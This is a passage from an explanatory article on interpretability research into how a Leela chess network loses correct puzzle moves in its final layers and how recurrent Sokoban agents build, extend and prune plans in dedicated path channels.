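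The network tends to forget puzzles whose solution involves a sacrifice. These make up 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but the filters favour sacrifices, so an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. In that set, the solution involved a sacrifice in 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles and 26 per cent of solved ones. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network's output was a quiet move instead.

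The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described also occurs in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. To test whether the intermediate solutions depend on look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led after layer 13. When they zeroed the single attention weight in layer 12, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they zeroed all the head's other weights together. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. At least a substantial minority of these solutions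 therefore depend on look-ahead, while general preferences for checks and captures may be enough to produce some of the others.

The network drops the correct move very late. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, that move still led after the last attention operation, so only the final feedforward network could have displaced it. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it visited the correct move most in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, so the training objective doesn't require the network to drop these moves.

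The value output doesn't reflect the solution either. It gave these positions an average winning chance of 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved puzzles. Its estimate rose to 75.6 per cent only after the researchers played the correct move on the board. A middle layer favours the right move, but neither output reflects it, so it is a little strong to say that the network as a whole has found the answer.

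### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves, which helps in most games but hurts in puzzles that require a sacrifice. To test this, they used hand-written scores from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as how seriously the opponent threatens the player's pieces. They calculated how much each layer's favoured moves would change each score on average. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

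To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, the researchers looked for a direction in the hidden state that controls the preference. They computed the gradient of the final policy's preference for reducing threats with respect to the state after layer 13, and averaged it over ordinary positions. Shifting the vectors of all 64 squares against this direction by half their typical length recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the direction or size of the shift. On the unfiltered set, similar steering raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent when the researchers chose its strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other. Random directions helped much less.

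This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the output's mistakes. It is weaker evidence that steering recovers a solution the network had already found, because with the same shift the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the unfiltered puzzles that no layer had solved before. Aggressive moves are often correct in puzzles. The network solved a higher share of the forgotten puzzles in that set, 62.4 per cent, so an earlier solution does seem to matter, although those puzzles may also have needed a smaller push. Overall, the shift led the network to solve 519 more puzzles but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

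### Better on average, worse on single boards

The last layer corrects more puzzles than it spoils. After layer 13, the correct move ranked first in 76.7 per cent of the solved puzzles, so the last layer fixed the rest, about 5,500. In the forgotten set, it displaced a correct move from first place 3,781 times. The tournament ratings show only the net result of these changes, much as HRM's smooth average loss hid the sudden jumps on individual Sudoku puzzles.

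The same problem affects the claim that each layer lowers some objective. One candidate objective is the cross-entropy between a layer's policy and the policy that Leela's search would produce, a measure of how poorly the first predicts the second. From layer 13 to the output, it fell from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved puzzles but rose from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten ones. The network may lower this objective on average, much as the image classifiers lower their loss, but not on every board. It also couldn't calculate the objective without running the search. The shift from aggressive to safe moves suggests that different layers favour different things, and no one has identified a fixed score that falls at every layer. None of these studies compared the layers' updates with the gradient of such a score.

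A more basic doubt is whether the intermediate favourites are drafts at all. Each layer may just add to the scores of certain moves without revising an earlier answer, as the later layers of language models seem to do. The lens would then show only which move has the highest score so far, and the final feedforward network could add a large contribution in favour of safe moves, whichever moves scored highest in earlier layers.

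The lens may also pick up the network's look-ahead rather than a draft of its answer, because it decodes whatever a square's vector contains as a proposal for the current move. In the solved puzzle with the knight sacrifice, for example, the favourite after layer 12 was the rook move to h6, which is the third move of the solution.

Results from another chess network suggest that such readings at least track when a move's score builds up. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Litman removed attention heads one at a time to find those that matter for a fork (here, an attack on the king and queen at once). When the requested rating was raised from 700 to 2500, with the weights unchanged, the heads that mattered were on average 0.52 to 0.88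 layers deeper. Under a logit lens, the fork also reached three quarters of its final score in later layers at higher ratings. But the computation behind outright blunders moved deeper too, so later computation is not necessarily better.

A more direct test would shift the state after layer 12 just enough to swap the scores of the two leading moves, while disturbing the information about future moves as little as possible. If later layers use the draft answer, their contributions should change. If their contributions stay the same and the shift carries through to the final scores, the layers are adding to the scores without using the draft.

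## A Sokoban agent that extends and prunes a plan

Researchers have run this kind of test on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Most of the experiments use levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, in 2019. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its eight neighbours, along with a summary of the whole board. The three layers run three times before each move, and each pass through all three is called a tick. The weights are the same for every tick and every move, and the hidden state carries over from one move to the next.

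The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving levels and putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every move. It has no built-in simulator of the game and no search program, yet it solves more levels if it is made to stay still at the start. Each skipped move, which researchers call a thinking step, gives it three extra ticks.

### Reading the plan square by square

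Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each probe has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". They scored the probes by F1, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms. The table gives the average F1 over the five classes, so that the very common "never" doesn't dominate the score.

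| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board itself | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the hidden state, layers 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.87 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the board itself | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the hidden state, layers 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.94 |

The input-only baseline is easy to beat, because a probe given one square of the board has no information about where the other walls and boxes are. Probing the agent at different points in training is a better control. The probes' scores rose mostly in the early stages, so the way the layers mix information between squares can't explain the scores by itself. The agent also began to benefit from thinking steps during the same period.

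Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five moves in 1,000 games and decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. In all three layers, the decoded plan matched what the agent later did more closely with more ticks. However, this match would also improve if the agent were settling on a bad plan.

A set of hand-made levels avoids this problem. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target at the mouth of a corridor. Doing so blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor had length 2, one step for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. In decoded examples with the longest corridor, the planned path grew backwards from the far end. When the path reached the mouth, the plan for the first box changed, and the agent pushed that box out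 of the way.

In other examples, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues compared this to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the published findings. The teams recovered 76 per cent of the findings on average but missed the bidirectional search, which is apparently easy to overlook.

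### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the decoded plan by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the hidden state at the squares of the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with results for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

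| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most cases, so part of the effect may come from merely disturbing the short route. But in the examples Bush and colleagues decoded, the new plan followed the long route well beyond the squares they had edited, so later ticks had evidently built on the edit.

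They also edited the state in 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. When they added the missing piece of the draft plan, either a step into the corridor or a push that moved the first box aside, the agent solved many of these levels without the extra computation.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on a similar agent in much harder levels. Their probe predicted over 90 per cent of box pushes 50 moves ahead. Editing the planned direction of a push had the intended effect in 49 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck. Edits to the agent's own planned steps worked in only 7 and 21 per cent of cases, which suggests that the agent represents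 its plan mainly as box pushes. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually returned to a better plan, so later steps repair the plan as well as use it.

### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin within the first five moves of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that circling gives the agent time to improve its plan before it makes a push it cannot undo.

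Several results support this. At the start of a circle, the plan's F1 score averaged 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other games. It then rose by 0.96 points per move, compared with 0.60 outside circles. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers instead replaced a circle that was about to begin with the same number of thinking steps, the agent's next 30 or more moves matched its original ones in at least 60 per cent of levels. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary by the same team, reports that this kind of replacement eliminated 82 per cent of circles.

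In a further experiment, they trained versions of the agent that were penalised less for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so, while the total time they spent standing or circling stayed roughly constant. Some circles may still be accidents, but most seem to be a way to gain extra ticks. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) explains theoretically why training can produce such behaviour. An action that only changes the agent's internal state is worthwhile if it leads to a better choice of action afterwards.

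### Channels that hold the path

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights directly. The hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They inspected every channel and found 59 that store planned movements, which they call path channels. In a box-right channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

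Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover those 10 to 50 moves ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the second push moves to a short-term channel.

To check their labels, the researchers stopped groups of channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels. Editing the box and agent channels directly changed the next move as intended 88 per cent of the time.

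### Extending a path through a corridor

The plan in the path channels grows through kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how each square affects its neighbours. In an idealised example, a corridor is seven squares long, with a box on the first square and a target on the seventh. The agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6, so the finished plan is a high value on each of those squares in a box-right channel.

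1. The layers that process the image of the board activate the channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 6, next to the target.
2. A forward kernel passes activation from square 1 to square 2, while a backward kernel passes it from square 6 to square 5.
3. The next update fills squares 3 and 4, and the two ends meet.

Extending the path only from the box would take five updates instead of two. The turn kernels, which pass activation between channels for different directions, are weaker, so a path tends to go straight until something blocks it.

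If square 5 is a wall, it contributes negative values to the path channels, and the backward kernel passes these on just as it does positive values. This lowers the values at square 4, then 3, 2 and 1, erasing the path that had started to grow from the box. If a detour begins with a push down from square 1, that push no longer has a strong competitor and its path can grow.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a real 20 × 20 level. A path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and hit a second wall. Negative values then spread back along the failed branch, and a new branch grew from the junction until it met the path from the box. When they forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the plan went through it instead.

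They repeated this edit in 512 levels, wherever a planned square had lost more than half its activation after a neighbouring square turned negative. It prevented the loss in 85 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 49 per cent in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

If the network only extended paths, it would be assembling a plan piece by piece, as in long multiplication. Because it also removes failed branches from its draft plan and grows others in their place, the process is refinement.

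### How one path wins

When a box has two good routes, such as down then right or right then down, both can appear in the path channels at first. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at every square, so a slightly stronger direction suppresses the other within a move or two. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

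This changes an earlier conclusion. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues suggested, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They found neither competing plans held at the same time nor a value for each plan. The path channels provide the competing plans, and their activations partly serve as a value. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a slide presentation of the later work, calls this "sort of a value function" and describes the agent as a mesa-optimiser.

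The mechanism resembles discrete search more than gradient descent. It extends paths square by square, marks dead ends and keeps one branch. An earlier maze-solving network works similarly. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a blog post about a project that led to the Sokoban research, describes how the network spreads negative values from dead ends and positive ones from the start and goal until only the correct path remains.

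Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more Sokoban agents that they trained separately. But they can't yet explain how an agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan it chooses.

### Could the competition be lowering an objective?

The network doesn't compare the lengths of routes, although plan length is the obvious candidate for an objective because training penalises every move. It normally finds short routes because they take fewer updates to complete. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two unfinished routes for one box, of 13 and 7 squares. When each had two squares missing, both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger activation and suppressed the shorter one. The short route won when they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the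 short one.

Bush and colleagues had seen a related failure. In five examples, they removed a wall during the game to open a shorter route. The decoded plan switched to it in three and kept the longer route in the other two.

Another possible objective is an energy that measures how well the parts of a plan fit together. For the corridor, let r(s) be the activation for a push right from square s and d(s) the activation for a push down. Let u(s) be the contribution of the board, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls. Then define

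E = ½ Σ r(s)² − w Σ r(s)r(s+1) + v Σ r(s)d(s) − Σ u(s)r(s)

where w and v are positive. E is low when neighbouring squares agree, when the two directions don't compete for a square, and when the path avoids walls. A gradient step of size η changes r(s) to

(1 − η)r(s) + η[w(r(s−1) + r(s+1)) − v·d(s) + u(s)]

The terms in w extend the path forwards and backwards, the term in v is the inhibition from the other direction, and u(s) starts and stops paths. So an idealised version of the mechanism is gradient descent on E, at least for the right-hand pushes.

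This works only because squares 3 and 4 affect each other equally, which makes the Jacobian symmetric. The trained network has separate forward and backward kernels, spread over several channels and layers, and they need not be equally strong. It also multiplies signals together in ways the formula leaves out. No one appears to have tested whether its Jacobian is close to symmetric.

Even if it were, E would measure whether a plan is consistent, not whether it is short or solves the level. The description would be useful if it predicted something that isn't obvious from the kernels alone, such as whether the plan always settles. There is some reason to doubt that it does. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the recurrent weights by 40 per cent to help the network with a 40 × 40 level, part of the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere changed erratically at every step.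 Gradient descent can also behave erratically when its steps are too long, so this doesn't rule out an energy. A more useful test would be to calculate E for two competing partial plans in a new level and see whether it predicts the winner better than counting the squares each plan still lacks.
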